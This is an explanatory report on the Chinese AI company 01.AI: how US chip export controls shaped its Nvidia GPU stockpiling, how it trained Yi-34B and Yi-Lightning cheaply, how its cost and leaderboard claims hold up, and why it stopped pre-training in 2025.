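# 01.AI and the US chip export controls: stockpiling, training under scarcity and what the case shows

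## US chip rules and 01.AI's chip purchases, 2022 to 2023

01.AI is a Beijing company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist turned investor, founded it in 2023. In its first months it bought a large supply of chips from the American company Nvidia, because Lee expected the United States to tighten its export controls, the rules that forbid the sale of certain advanced chips to China or require a licence for it. US officials wrote the controls to hold back advanced AI in China, above all for military use. In 2024 01.AI trained a well-ranked model on a modest cluster of chips, and then it stopped training large models. Its history is one example of how a company worked under the controls, and much of the account is in Lee's words.

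Lee was born in Taiwan and worked at Apple, Microsoft and Google, where he ran the China operations (Muppidi and Osawa, *China AI Star Kai-Fu Lee Hits Startup Headwinds in U.S*). He went on to head Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing investment firm, and kept that job when he became chief executive of 01.AI. He began assembling a team in March 2023 and started operations in June, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Kai-Fu Lee Builds $1 Billion Startup in Eight Months* (2023). By early November, a funding round that included the cloud unit of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba had valued the company at more than $1 billion. Sinovation also invested. The company had more than 100 employees by then, including former colleagues of Lee's from the American companies and Chinese nationals who had been working abroad.

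### What the chips do

Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, is mostly arithmetic. The model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The training program feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one), measures how wrong the predictions were, and nudges every parameter so that they would have been slightly less wrong. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the total number of operations at

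C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Most of these operations are multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers, and a great many of them can run side by side. A GPU (graphics processing unit), a kind of processor that Nvidia first sold for video games, does thousands at once.

01.AI's first large model had 34 billion parameters (N). If the number of training tokens (D) is rounded to one trillion, training takes about 2 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for this work in 2022, has a peak speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 40 per cent of that is a good result in practice. At that rate, the job takes some 450,000 GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour), or about 52 years on a single A100 and 19 days on a thousand.

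The 19-day figure assumes that a thousand GPUs can work together without delaying one another, which requires fast connections between them. Training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 34 billion parameters needs about 540 gigabytes, while the larger version of the A100 holds 80. Engineers therefore split the model across several GPUs, which must constantly pass intermediate results to one another. Other groups of GPUs hold copies of the model and train on different text, and all the copies must combine their corrections after every step. GPUs sit idle while they wait for this data. Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* notes that slower transfer means longer training. Training a large model thus requires many chips and fast connections between them, and the first US rule restricted chips based on their calculation speed and connection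 speed.

### The 2022 rule and the chips Nvidia made to fit under it

The restrictions began on 26 August 2022, when the US government privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China (including Hong Kong) or Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, according to the company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia had warned investors it could lose up to $400 million in sales.

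A general rule followed on 7 October. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, and the part on chips took effect on 21 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added a new entry, numbered 3A090, to the list of controlled goods. A chip fell under the entry if it met two conditions together:

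- it could exchange data with other chips (memory aside) at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions;
- its processing score was 4,800 or more, where the score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

The bureau's example for the second condition is a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both score 4,800. The A100, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores 4,992. Its links run at 600 gigabytes a second, so it narrowly met both conditions.

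Exporters of such chips to China had to apply for a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. The requirement also covered re-exports from third countries and transfers within China. The bureau gave military reasons for the rules, saying that advanced chips help to design and test weapons, speed up military planning and run mass surveillance.

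The entry covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia left the processing power alone and slowed the links between chips. The first chip it changed this way was the A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers. A Chinese distributor's website listed its chip-to-chip transfer rate as 400 gigabytes a second, against the A100's 600, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronews (2022). Nvidia said buyers could not reprogram the chip to go faster. This mattered legally because the entry also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate.

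In March 2023 Nvidia confirmed that it had also made a Chinese version of the H100, called the H800. A source in the Chinese chip industry told Reuters that the H800's links ran at about half the speed of the H100's. Nvidia declined to describe the difference. Reuters reported that the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the H800.

Because of their slower links, exchanging the same data takes 50% longer on an A800 than on an A100, and about twice as long on an H800 as on an H100. Total training time increases by less, since GPUs spend much of their time calculating and good engineers schedule data transfers to run during the calculations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged a year after the first rule that chips outside it could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.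 Under the controls in force when 01.AI was founded in March 2023, the company could lawfully order a somewhat less capable version of the best chip on the market.

### How the October 2023 rule closed that route

On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping link speed as a test (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). From then on, a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under control. The A800 had kept the A100's processing power, so it now needed a licence whatever its link speed, as did the H800. Nvidia's securities filing of that day (2023) lists both among the affected products, along with the A100, the H100 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers.

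The department also tried to anticipate the next redesign. A customer who was refused one powerful chip might buy several small ones and connect them, so the Bureau of Industry and Security added a second measure, performance density, which is roughly a chip's processing score divided by its area. A chip with a score of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. Sellers of some weaker data-centre chips below these limits had to notify the bureau in advance, and officials then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

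The bureau cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad that contained them. It therefore also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the goods were going. It only asked cloud providers and others for comments on remote access, which is the use of chips in another country's data centre over the internet.

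The new rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was pushing to deliver some of the 2024 orders before that date, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2023) summarised. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to data-centre chips with a score of 4,800 or more, according to a company filing reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Nvidia soon had to design another set of chips for China, and Lim (2024) found in *Nvidia is working on its approach to China* that Chinese customers were less keen on the weaker replacements.

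When a commenter on the 2022 rule asked for longer delays before such rules take effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for future supercomputers. But the 2022 thresholds had much the same effect for GPUs, because they let Nvidia sell A800s, and later H800s, to China without a licence for about a year, until 23 October 2023. 01.AI existed for the last seven months of that period.

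### The stockpile

Lee used the gap to buy Nvidia chips. He told Bloomberg in November 2023 that 01.AI had been buying them since "earlier this year" and now had what it needed for the foreseeable future. The company borrowed from Sinovation, Lee's own investment firm, to pay for them. "We basically bet the farm and overspent our original bank account," he said. He called the American restrictions "regrettable".

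Lee bought the chips before the October 2023 rule, when Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800 freely. Nunwick (2023) reported in *Signal*, from Lee's interview with Bloomberg's television channel, that he did so because he expected tighter restrictions. A new company with no product or revenue spent borrowed money on hardware before it needed it. This was a financial cost of the controls, separate from any shortage of chips, and 01.AI bore it before any rule had stopped a delivery to the company.

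In the television interview, Lee said the supply would last about 18 months, which from November 2023 means until about May 2025. Asked whether China could make equivalent or nearly equivalent chips within a year and a half, he was doubtful and said "the jury is out", according to Shilov in *Chinese AI Firm Stockpiled 18 Months of Nvidia GPUs Before Export Ban*. The company therefore had a limited supply and no clear replacement. By January 2024, 01.AI was at least exploring how to use Chinese chips alongside its Nvidia ones, according to Liang and Howarth in *Kai-Fu Lee predicts overhaul of China's AI industry*.

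He also told Bloomberg that the market would form "two parallel universes". American companies would supply the United States and other countries, Chinese companies would supply China and anyone else who used Chinese products, and the two would rarely compete for the same customers. This forecast fitted poorly with his own plans, since he wanted 01.AI to become a global company and that same month presented its first large model to Bloomberg as an alternative for the global market as well as for China.

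In November 2023 Lee did not specify which chips he had bought. Six months later Rai (2024) partly identified them in *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'*, reporting that Alibaba had provided an additional supply of H100s and that 01.AI had supplemented these with H800s. Lee said that the company had trained its models on H100s "legally brought into China".

The H100s are harder to account for than the H800s. Nvidia had needed a licence to send H100s to China since August 2022, before the chip was on general sale, and the October 2022 rule extended the requirement to re-exports and to transfers within China. A licence would explain the H100s, but the bureau's policy was to refuse most applications. Lee may have meant the H100 family, including H800s, although Rai's article distinguishes between the two. He did not say how 01.AI could have bought H100s legally, so his assurance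 is the only evidence that it did.

In these interviews Lee did not say how many chips there were, what they cost, or who legally owned them. Since 01.AI had a loan from Sinovation and a supply from Alibaba, the owner could have been 01.AI or one of its backers. 01.AI's fundraising gives only a faint idea of the scale. In May 2024 Lee told Rai that he was about to close the second part of a $250 million round.

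The "18 months" figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number of chips, because a GPU can still be used for training after a year and a half. Shilov suggested that Lee had in mind a schedule of ever larger models, which the stock could support for about 18 months, and this is the most natural reading. The figure then depends on the schedule as much as on the stock, since chips that are ample for a company content with small models could be far too few for one trying to catch the leaders. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 01.AI had 1,000 GPUs. Over 18 months they would provide about 13 million GPU-hours, enough for nearly thirty training runs of the size worked out earlier, or for one run nearly thirty times as large. Some of those hours would also have to go to failed experiments and to answering users' queries.

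The way the number was repeated suggests the same thing. In January 2024, two months after the first interview, Liang and Howarth wrote that the company's reserve was still enough for "the next 18 months". 01.AI may have bought or received more chips in the meantime, or Lee may simply have been using a round figure again.

### Yi-34B

The first notable product of this computing power was Yi-34B, an open-weight model that 01.AI released in November 2023. The company published the model's 34 billion trained parameters so that anyone could run and adapt it. It works in Chinese and English. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and compare their scores, ranked it first among pre-trained base models, which have not yet been tuned to hold a conversation. Bloomberg reported that it beat Meta's Llama 2, which Lee called the "gold standard" of open models, on important measures. Nunwick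 lists its reported strengths as including common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and coding.

This was quick for a company that had started operations in June. Its model had beaten Llama 2, which was among the best models that anyone could download, but the strongest models of the time, led by OpenAI's GPT-4, were closed and considerably better. Lee had chosen the model's size so that customers could run it on computers that were not prohibitively expensive, and he released a version with 6 billion parameters for those with less to spend.

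Yi-34B is evidence only about the 2022 rule. 01.AI released it within three weeks of the government stopping sales of the A800 and H800, using chips it had already acquired. The model shows that a well-funded newcomer could match the best open models of 2023 under the 2022 thresholds. The tighter rule could constrain 01.AI only once the company needed more chips than it had.

Lee told Bloomberg that the company was already working on a model of more than 100 billion parameters, which it would keep proprietary and measure against GPT-4. By the rule of thumb above, training a model three times the size of Yi-34B takes three times the computation on the same amount of text, and nine times if the amount of text also triples.

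## Training a competitive model on about 2,000 GPUs, 2024

01.AI had a fixed supply of chips, so in 2024 Lee argued for using them carefully. *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he told a Fortune conference in Hong Kong on 27 March that a start-up with too many researchers, all free to try their own ideas, would quickly run out of money. He blamed that approach for Google losing its lead to OpenAI. He admired Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm, for picking one obscure research result and putting nearly all its effort into turning it into a product. He said 01.AI would do the same and be "very, very diligent" about saving GPUs.

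Every experiment occupies chips, so running fewer at once leaves a company more chips for its main model but fewer chances to discover anything new. The approach suits a company that can read what others have found. In May, Lee called American scientists unrivalled at breakthrough research, hoped they would keep writing papers, and said that 01.AI read every one carefully.

He made those remarks at a press briefing about Yi-Large, the closed model of more than 100 billion parameters that 01.AI had just released. Wenxuecity (2024), a Chinese-language website, carried a transcript. Lee said that fewer than 100 people at 01.AI worked on models and infrastructure, against 2,000 at Google and 1,000 at OpenAI, and that it trained its models with less than a tenth of their compute. When a journalist suggested that 01.AI's total computing power was perhaps 5% of the giants', he accepted the figure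 and said it had been the same a year earlier.

The claim of "less than a tenth" is plausible for a single model. *Compute-intensive models*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, lists Yi-Large at 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵, a ratio of about 9%. Both numbers are rough, and Epoch AI had to guess how much text 01.AI used.

Lee later admitted in Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025) that Yi-Large was neither fast nor cheap to run. In May or June 2024 he dropped a plan for a still larger version and turned from very large models to faster, cheaper ones. His engineers were already working on a different design, which 01.AI released as Yi-Lightning on 16 October 2024.

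### How 01.AI saved compute in training

01.AI described its methods in the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024). The most important was a mixture-of-experts design, which other developers were also adopting.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture of experts, engineers replace the feed-forward network with many separate networks, called experts, and add a small router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The layer combines those experts' outputs.

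In the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, N counts only the parameters that are active for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By this rule, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model of the same size would need 18 times as many but would probably be somewhat better, so the saving for equal quality is smaller. 01.AI did not publish Yi-Lightning's parameter count, so nobody outside the company can do the same calculation for it.

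01.AI also split each expert into smaller ones and had each token use more of them, which allows more combinations of experts for the same amount of computation. Splitting them too finely slowed training because more data had to travel between GPUs, so the engineers stopped well short of the finest split.

The experts sit on different GPUs. If the router favours a few of them, some GPUs are overloaded while the rest wait. The usual remedy adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

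L = α × E × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α sets the weight of the penalty. With eight experts and tokens spread evenly, the part after α equals 8 × 8 × (1/8 × 1/8) = 1. If every token goes to the same expert, it equals 8. Training therefore pushes the router towards an even spread.

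01.AI found this penalty too strict when it applied to every expert. To keep the hardware evenly busy and still leave the router some freedom, it kept the penalty at a tiny weight (10⁻⁶) and added two similar ones, computed over groups of experts (10⁻⁴) and over smaller partitions of those groups (10⁻³). Nvidia had slowed down traffic between GPUs in the H800, so this work would have mattered more if 01.AI's cluster contained H800s. In its technical report, the company mentions only Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include both the H100 and the H800.

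Other savings came from the order of training. 01.AI began with varied text, gradually shifted towards better material, and kept the best for a final stage of about 12.5% of the tokens. It could repeat that last stage for a new purpose without repeating the whole run. It also trained mostly on pieces of 8,192 tokens, which take less compute to process, and needed only another 20 billion tokens to teach the model to handle texts of 64,000 tokens.

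Finally, the engineers reduced wasted time. When a GPU fails, a training run has to go back to its last saved copy. 01.AI saved copies to memory in three to five seconds, where older methods took minutes, and tested machines before giving them work. The company reported that over 99% of its cluster's time went into useful training and cited figures above 90% for Meta, Google and Alibaba. On a run of 1.5 million GPU-hours, raising that share from 90% to 99% would save 135,000 GPU-hours, or $270,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That saving explains little of a gap of tens of millions of dollars.

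### How 01.AI made the model cheap to run

Several methods in the technical report reduce the cost of inference (running the trained model to answer users) but do little or nothing to reduce the cost of training.

When a model writes an answer, its attention layers use intermediate results (keys and values) for every earlier token. The software stores these in GPU memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recalculating them. The cache grows with the length of the text and limits how many users one GPU can serve.

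01.AI shrank it in two ways. In three out of every four attention layers, the model looks back only over a fixed window of recent tokens, so the cache for those layers stops growing. The fourth layer still covers the whole text, but neighbouring layers of this kind share one cache, which halves their memory. The company put the total saving at up to 82.8%. It did not give the length of the window, but 4,096 tokens would produce exactly this figure for a text of 65,536 tokens:

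- the full layers need 1/4 × 1/2 = 12.5% of the original cache;
- the window layers need 3/4 × 4,096/65,536 = 4.7%;
- together they need 17.2%, a saving of 82.8%.

The windows also save some calculation during training, but mainly on long texts, which made up a small part of it.

01.AI's inference software also ran the model with 8-bit numbers, which Hopper chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Better scheduling kept the GPUs busy 95% of the time under heavy load, compared with less than 70% in typical systems. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee on AI’s next frontier*, Lee said the system also stored calculations it might need again and loaded them from memory, which is cheaper than GPU time. He said 01.AI planned for fast inference from the start, whereas most companies designed models to be easy to train.

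The company charged 0.99 yuan, about 14 US cents, per million tokens. Five months earlier it had priced Yi-Large at $2.50 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, according to Rai. Lee said the new price was about one-thirtieth of GPT-4o's and still left a small profit, which is consistent with the inference cost he gave of 10 cents per million tokens. The low price doesn't show that training was cheap, since a model that is expensive to train can still cost little to run. But inference also needs GPUs, and Lee had to serve his customers from the same limited supply.

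### The $3 million figure

In his best-known claim, Lee said that 01.AI had trained the model with 2,000 GPUs for $3 million, while GPT-4 had cost $80 million to $100 million (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs*).

At $2 per GPU-hour, a reasonable rental price for an H100 in late 2024, $3 million buys 1.5 million GPU-hours, or 31 days on 2,000 GPUs. This is consistent with Lee's statement on social media that training took one month on 2,000 H100s. From Lee's figures, Epoch AI estimates in its database that training used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed.

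At the launch, however, Lee said that training took a month and a half and cost over $3 million, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). In the same interview, he said that a production run cost $3 million to $4 million. Six and a half weeks on 2,000 GPUs is about 2.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost $4.4 million at $2 an hour. The shorter period may cover only part of the process. Either way, the estimated cost of the run is between $3 million and $4.5 million.

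DeepSeek's figures make this more credible. The company reported that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s and cost $5.6 million, which is also $2 an hour. Yi-Lightning would then have taken between half and four-fifths as many GPU-hours. DeepSeek published the sizes of its model and training text, so outsiders can test its numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) did so with standard formulas and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported total.

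Lee also suggested that "excellent detailed engineering" had broken the "scaling law", the observation that models improve predictably with more compute. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, however, concluded that DeepSeek's design still followed the known scaling laws. DeepSeek had lowered its costs by using fewer active parameters, which put it at a different point on the same curve. Yi-Lightning's numbers are consistent with this explanation, since 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations would be enough, for example, to train a model with 25 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens.

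Tom's Hardware confused the price of the chips with the cost of using them for a month when it objected that the numbers were inconsistent. It calculated that 2,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $6 million. The correct total is $60 million, which makes the objection look stronger, but the owner still has the chips after the month ends.

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run cost only $40 million in depreciation and electricity. At their depreciation rate of about 32% a year, chips worth $60 million would lose about $1.6 million in value over 31 days. Chips account for an average of 44% of the cost of a run, and servers, networking and energy make up the rest, so the total would be about $3.7 million, or less if the chips were no longer new.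 Lee's figure is therefore believable as the cost of one run, but the $60 million is a better guide to what a newcomer would need to start.

### The comparison with GPT-4

By Lee's figures, Yi-Lightning cost about one-thirtieth as much as GPT-4, but the two amounts may cover different things. His $80 million to $100 million for GPT-4 is at least double the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for its final training run. They found that estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average, so Lee's range could be the rental price of one run. It could also be a fuller budget that includes experiments and salaries, since Lee did not specify what it covers.

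Comparing the number of training operations avoids this problem. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4 took about 14 times as many operations as Yi-Lightning, though given the uncertainty about GPT-4 alone, the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to nearly 30. At the speed and price assumed above for Yi-Lightning, GPT-4's operations would have cost about $39 million in 2024. Roughly a factor of two in Lee's comparison therefore comes from prices or accounting rather than from how well 01.AI trained its model.

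Much of the remaining factor of 14 is due to timing. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years before Yi-Lightning, and in that time the whole field learned to do more with less compute. Models from the same year make a fairer comparison. The table combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with test scores from the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report*. GPQA consists of hard science questions, MATH of competition math problems and HumanEval of programming tasks. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions exactly. In WildBench, GPT-4o graded the models' answers to real users' requests.

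| Model | Training operations | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Lightning | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 50.9 | 76.4 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 42.4 | 73.9 | 85.4 | 82.1 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 53.0 | 67.7 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4o, May version | no direct estimate | 51.9 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 87.6 | 59.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | no direct estimate | 57.8 | 74.0 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 54.7 |

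Meta's dense model took 25 times as many operations to train as Yi-Lightning, for broadly similar scores. DeepSeek's model, a mixture of experts like Yi-Lightning, took about as many operations as Yi-Lightning and scored slightly worse overall. 01.AI was therefore very efficient by the standards of 2024, but DeepSeek was nearly as efficient. Epoch AI guessed the compute for GPT-4o and Claude from their test scores, so those guesses cannot show how efficiently the models were trained.

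01.AI used "multiple advanced models", which it did not name, to produce sample answers for the later stages of training. If some of them came from other companies, 01.AI's costs do not include what those companies paid to train them.

The $3 million also leaves out failed runs, smaller experiments, salaries and data. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. If 01.AI's share was similar, it spent $13 million to $31 million on research and development compute in total. Cottier and colleagues found that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost of developing four well-known models.

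Keeping 2,000 GPUs for a year costs $35 million at $2 an hour. In January 2025 Lee said that 5,000 or 10,000 GPUs cost $200 million to $300 million a year, which would mean $60 million to $80 million for 2,000. The cost of the final training run is a poor measure of how much hardware a developer can do without, because export controls limit how many chips a company can have, and it also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

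### Sixth place on Chatbot Arena

Lee cited Yi-Lightning's rank on Chatbot Arena as evidence that the model was good. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard started by the research group LMSYS at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a question and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and the site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. On 16 October 2024 Yi-Lightning ranked sixth overall, level with Grok-2 from Elon Musk's xAI. It ranked second for questions in Chinese, third in mathematics and fourth in coding.

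01.AI announced that it had beaten GPT-4o, by which it meant the version from May. Yi-Lightning had a rating of 1,287 and that GPT-4o had 1,285. In a chess-type rating system, the expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in rating. For two points this gives 50.3%. Visitors liked the two models equally well.

That was still an achievement for a company of 01.AI's size. Wenhao Huang, who led its model training, argued in May that the Arena was harder to game than a fixed test because the questions came from users and nobody could prepare for them. He was right about the questions, but a developer can still train a model to write the sort of answer that people prefer, and 01.AI did so deliberately. In one late stage of training, its model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a second model trained on human ratings picked the best and the worst, and the first model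 was then trained to make answers like the best one more likely. The company called this kind of training "key" to its result on the Arena.

Yi-Lightning ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Arena and beat it clearly on WildBench, where a judge rates the answers. On tests that software can check, Claude was ahead by five to seven points on GPQA, HumanEval and IFEval, but not on MATH. 01.AI attributed the gap to having prioritized its own human assessments over academic tests. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) is more critical of leaderboards like the Arena, arguing that they measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well a model performs in long, consequential tasks.

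The ranking had another weakness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena let some favoured companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points, enough to make one of two equal models look likely to win 64% of the time. The main beneficiaries it identified were Meta, Google and Amazon. The paper is not evidence that 01.AI did this, and the practice may even have lowered 01.AI's rank, but it made small differences in rank very weak evidence of which model was better.

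The ranking is now out of date. About ten weeks after it, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which the software developer Simon Willison described as comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on benchmarks, and developers have since replaced all the models ranked near Yi-Lightning.

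## Why 01.AI stopped training large models, 2025 to 2026

When Lee launched Yi-Lightning in October 2024, he promised that 01.AI would "never abandon pre-training". TMTPost reported that he was answering claims that several of China's six leading model start-ups had already abandoned it. Lee had dropped a bigger version of Yi-Large four or five months earlier. Wenhao Huang, the head of pre-training, had left in August for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, and another core member of the team had left at about the same time, according to *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report* (Wu and Lu, 2025). Two months after Lee's promise, 01.AI began moving most of the team to Alibaba.

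### The handover to Alibaba

In mid-December 2024, 01.AI told its pre-training team and its infrastructure team, which ran the computing systems for training, that it was reassigning them. By the end of the month, the pre-training staff had offers from Tongyi, the Alibaba division that develops the Qwen models, and the infrastructure staff had offers from Alibaba Cloud. This account comes from KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, the English version of an interview Lee gave to the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr on 7 January 2025. TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025) reports that 36Kr had earlier described the event as a layoff of both entire teams, including staff in Silicon Valley. Lee said that a small training team and a small infrastructure team stayed.

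On 2 January 2025 01.AI and Alibaba Cloud announced a joint laboratory for industrial foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt for particular tasks). Alibaba leads the laboratory, and the 01.AI staff who moved there became Alibaba employees. Rumours soon spread that 01.AI had sold them, and sources told Wu and Lu that the companies had agreed on a price for a team of about 60. Lee denied selling the team, the infrastructure or any computing resources. In an interview carried by Wallstreetcn, he said the deal was not an acquisition of company assets but declined to say whether Alibaba had paid anything. Both accounts could be true, since a company can pay to take over a team without buying any assets.

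Lee described very large models as teachers for smaller ones. A very large model is too slow and expensive for most customers, but it can label examples for a smaller model to learn from, and write new training text once the smaller model has stopped improving on the real text available. Alibaba would train the teacher, and 01.AI would use it to train smaller models and sell products that used them. Lee argued that a company can make a good phone app without first writing another Android.

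Lee told 36Kr that only technology giants could afford to train very large models and that 01.AI would train nothing bigger than Yi-Lightning. He insisted that the company would still do pre-training, and a second version of Yi-Lightning was in progress. But he also told Wallstreetcn that no company should continue pre-training once its results were no better than the open models. He said Yi-Lightning still met that standard because no open model could yet replace it at its price and performance. DeepSeek-V3 had been released about two weeks earlier, and Lee praised DeepSeek and described its strengths as similar to 01.AI's.

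### From Yi-Lightning to DeepSeek

Later in January DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before answering. It matched OpenAI's comparable model at a much lower training cost, and people across China talked about it over the Lunar New Year holiday. Lee told Bloomberg Television on 20 March that chief executives had come back to work demanding DeepSeek for their companies, then found that the model alone had no connection to their databases and no ready-made applications for departments such as finance or customer service. When one chief executive asked his employees what they used it for, they said fortune telling. Lee posted the full exchange online, in NetEase's *彭博社对话李开复* ("Bloomberg talks to Kai-Fu Lee").

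01.AI had launched a platform for these companies, called Wanzhi, three days before the interview. It helps a business install DeepSeek's model securely, fine-tune it (train it further for a particular use), connect it to internal documents and build agents (programs that use the model to carry out tasks). Lee compared DeepSeek to the kernel of Windows, the core that few people can use by itself, and said 01.AI wanted to build the rest of Windows.

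About ten weeks earlier, Kai-Fu Lee had said that open models could not replace Yi-Lightning. By November 2025 he was advising start-ups to build on large companies' open models, to avoid competing where they had fewer resources. 01.AI did the same, which greatly reduced its research costs, according to Tencent News' *彭博社专访李开复* ("Bloomberg interviews Kai-Fu Lee").

01.AI gave up training in two steps. In mid-2024 it abandoned very large models, a decision it carried out by transferring staff that December. In early 2025 it switched from its own mid-sized models to models from DeepSeek. The two decisions may have had different causes.

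### "We don't own GPUs"

One rumour in January 2025 was that 01.AI had sold its GPUs to Alibaba. "We don't own GPUs, so it's impossible for us to sell them," Lee told 36Kr. He said the company trained its models through cloud services.

In November 2023, however, Lee had said, "We have stockpiled a lot of Nvidia chips." Bloomberg reported then that 01.AI had borrowed from Sinovation to buy them. Lee did not explain in the 36Kr interview what had happened to those chips, and any explanation is inference.

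Another company may have owned the chips from the start. Sinovation lent the money and could have kept the hardware in its own or an affiliate's name, with 01.AI paying to use it. Lee's denial would then be correct in a narrow legal sense.

Or 01.AI may have bought the chips and later passed them to a cloud provider, perhaps in return for computing time. Alibaba Cloud is the obvious candidate because it had invested in 01.AI and supplied it with chips. Lee's denial can be true only if the transfer happened before the rumours and was not part of the deal over the staff.

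Some or all of the "stockpile" may also have been GPU time in someone else's data centre that 01.AI had paid for in advance. This would help explain the "18 months", because a contract, unlike a GPU, runs out on a fixed date. But it fits poorly with Bloomberg's account, in which 01.AI was amassing the chips themselves.

Whether 01.AI owned or rented its GPUs affects how to interpret its exit. A company that has already paid for its GPUs can train another model for little more than the cost of electricity and staff, so it has more reason to continue than a company that rents them by the month and saves money as soon as it stops. Renting 2,000 GPUs for a year would have cost about $35 million, roughly two and a half times 01.AI's 2024 revenue of a little over 100 million yuan (about $14 million).

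### A shortage of chips

In November 2023, Lee estimated that 01.AI's chips would last until about May 2025. He dropped the larger version of Yi-Large about a year before then, and the staff began to move five months before. Unless that estimate was badly wrong, running out of chips was not the reason 01.AI stopped training large models.

01.AI could still have had too few chips for its next model. Lee did not say how large that model would have been, but a training run the size of GPT-4's, with about 14 times as many operations as Yi-Lightning's, would have taken about 14 months on 01.AI's 2,000 GPUs. It would have taken between five and six months on 5,000 GPUs and a little under three on 10,000. Lee had put the cost of clusters of those two sizes at $200 million to $300 million a year.

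The controls made such an expansion harder. Because even the H800 was now restricted, 01.AI would have had to rent GPUs from Chinese companies that already had them, use Chinese chips, or use GPUs remotely, which the October 2023 rule had left open. Scarcity may also have raised the price. Lee's figures work out at about $4.60 per GPU-hour for the smaller cluster and $3.40 for the larger one, well above the $2 that DeepSeek used in its cost calculations a few weeks earlier. Lee did not say what his figures covered, so some of the difference could be staff, electricity or networking costs.

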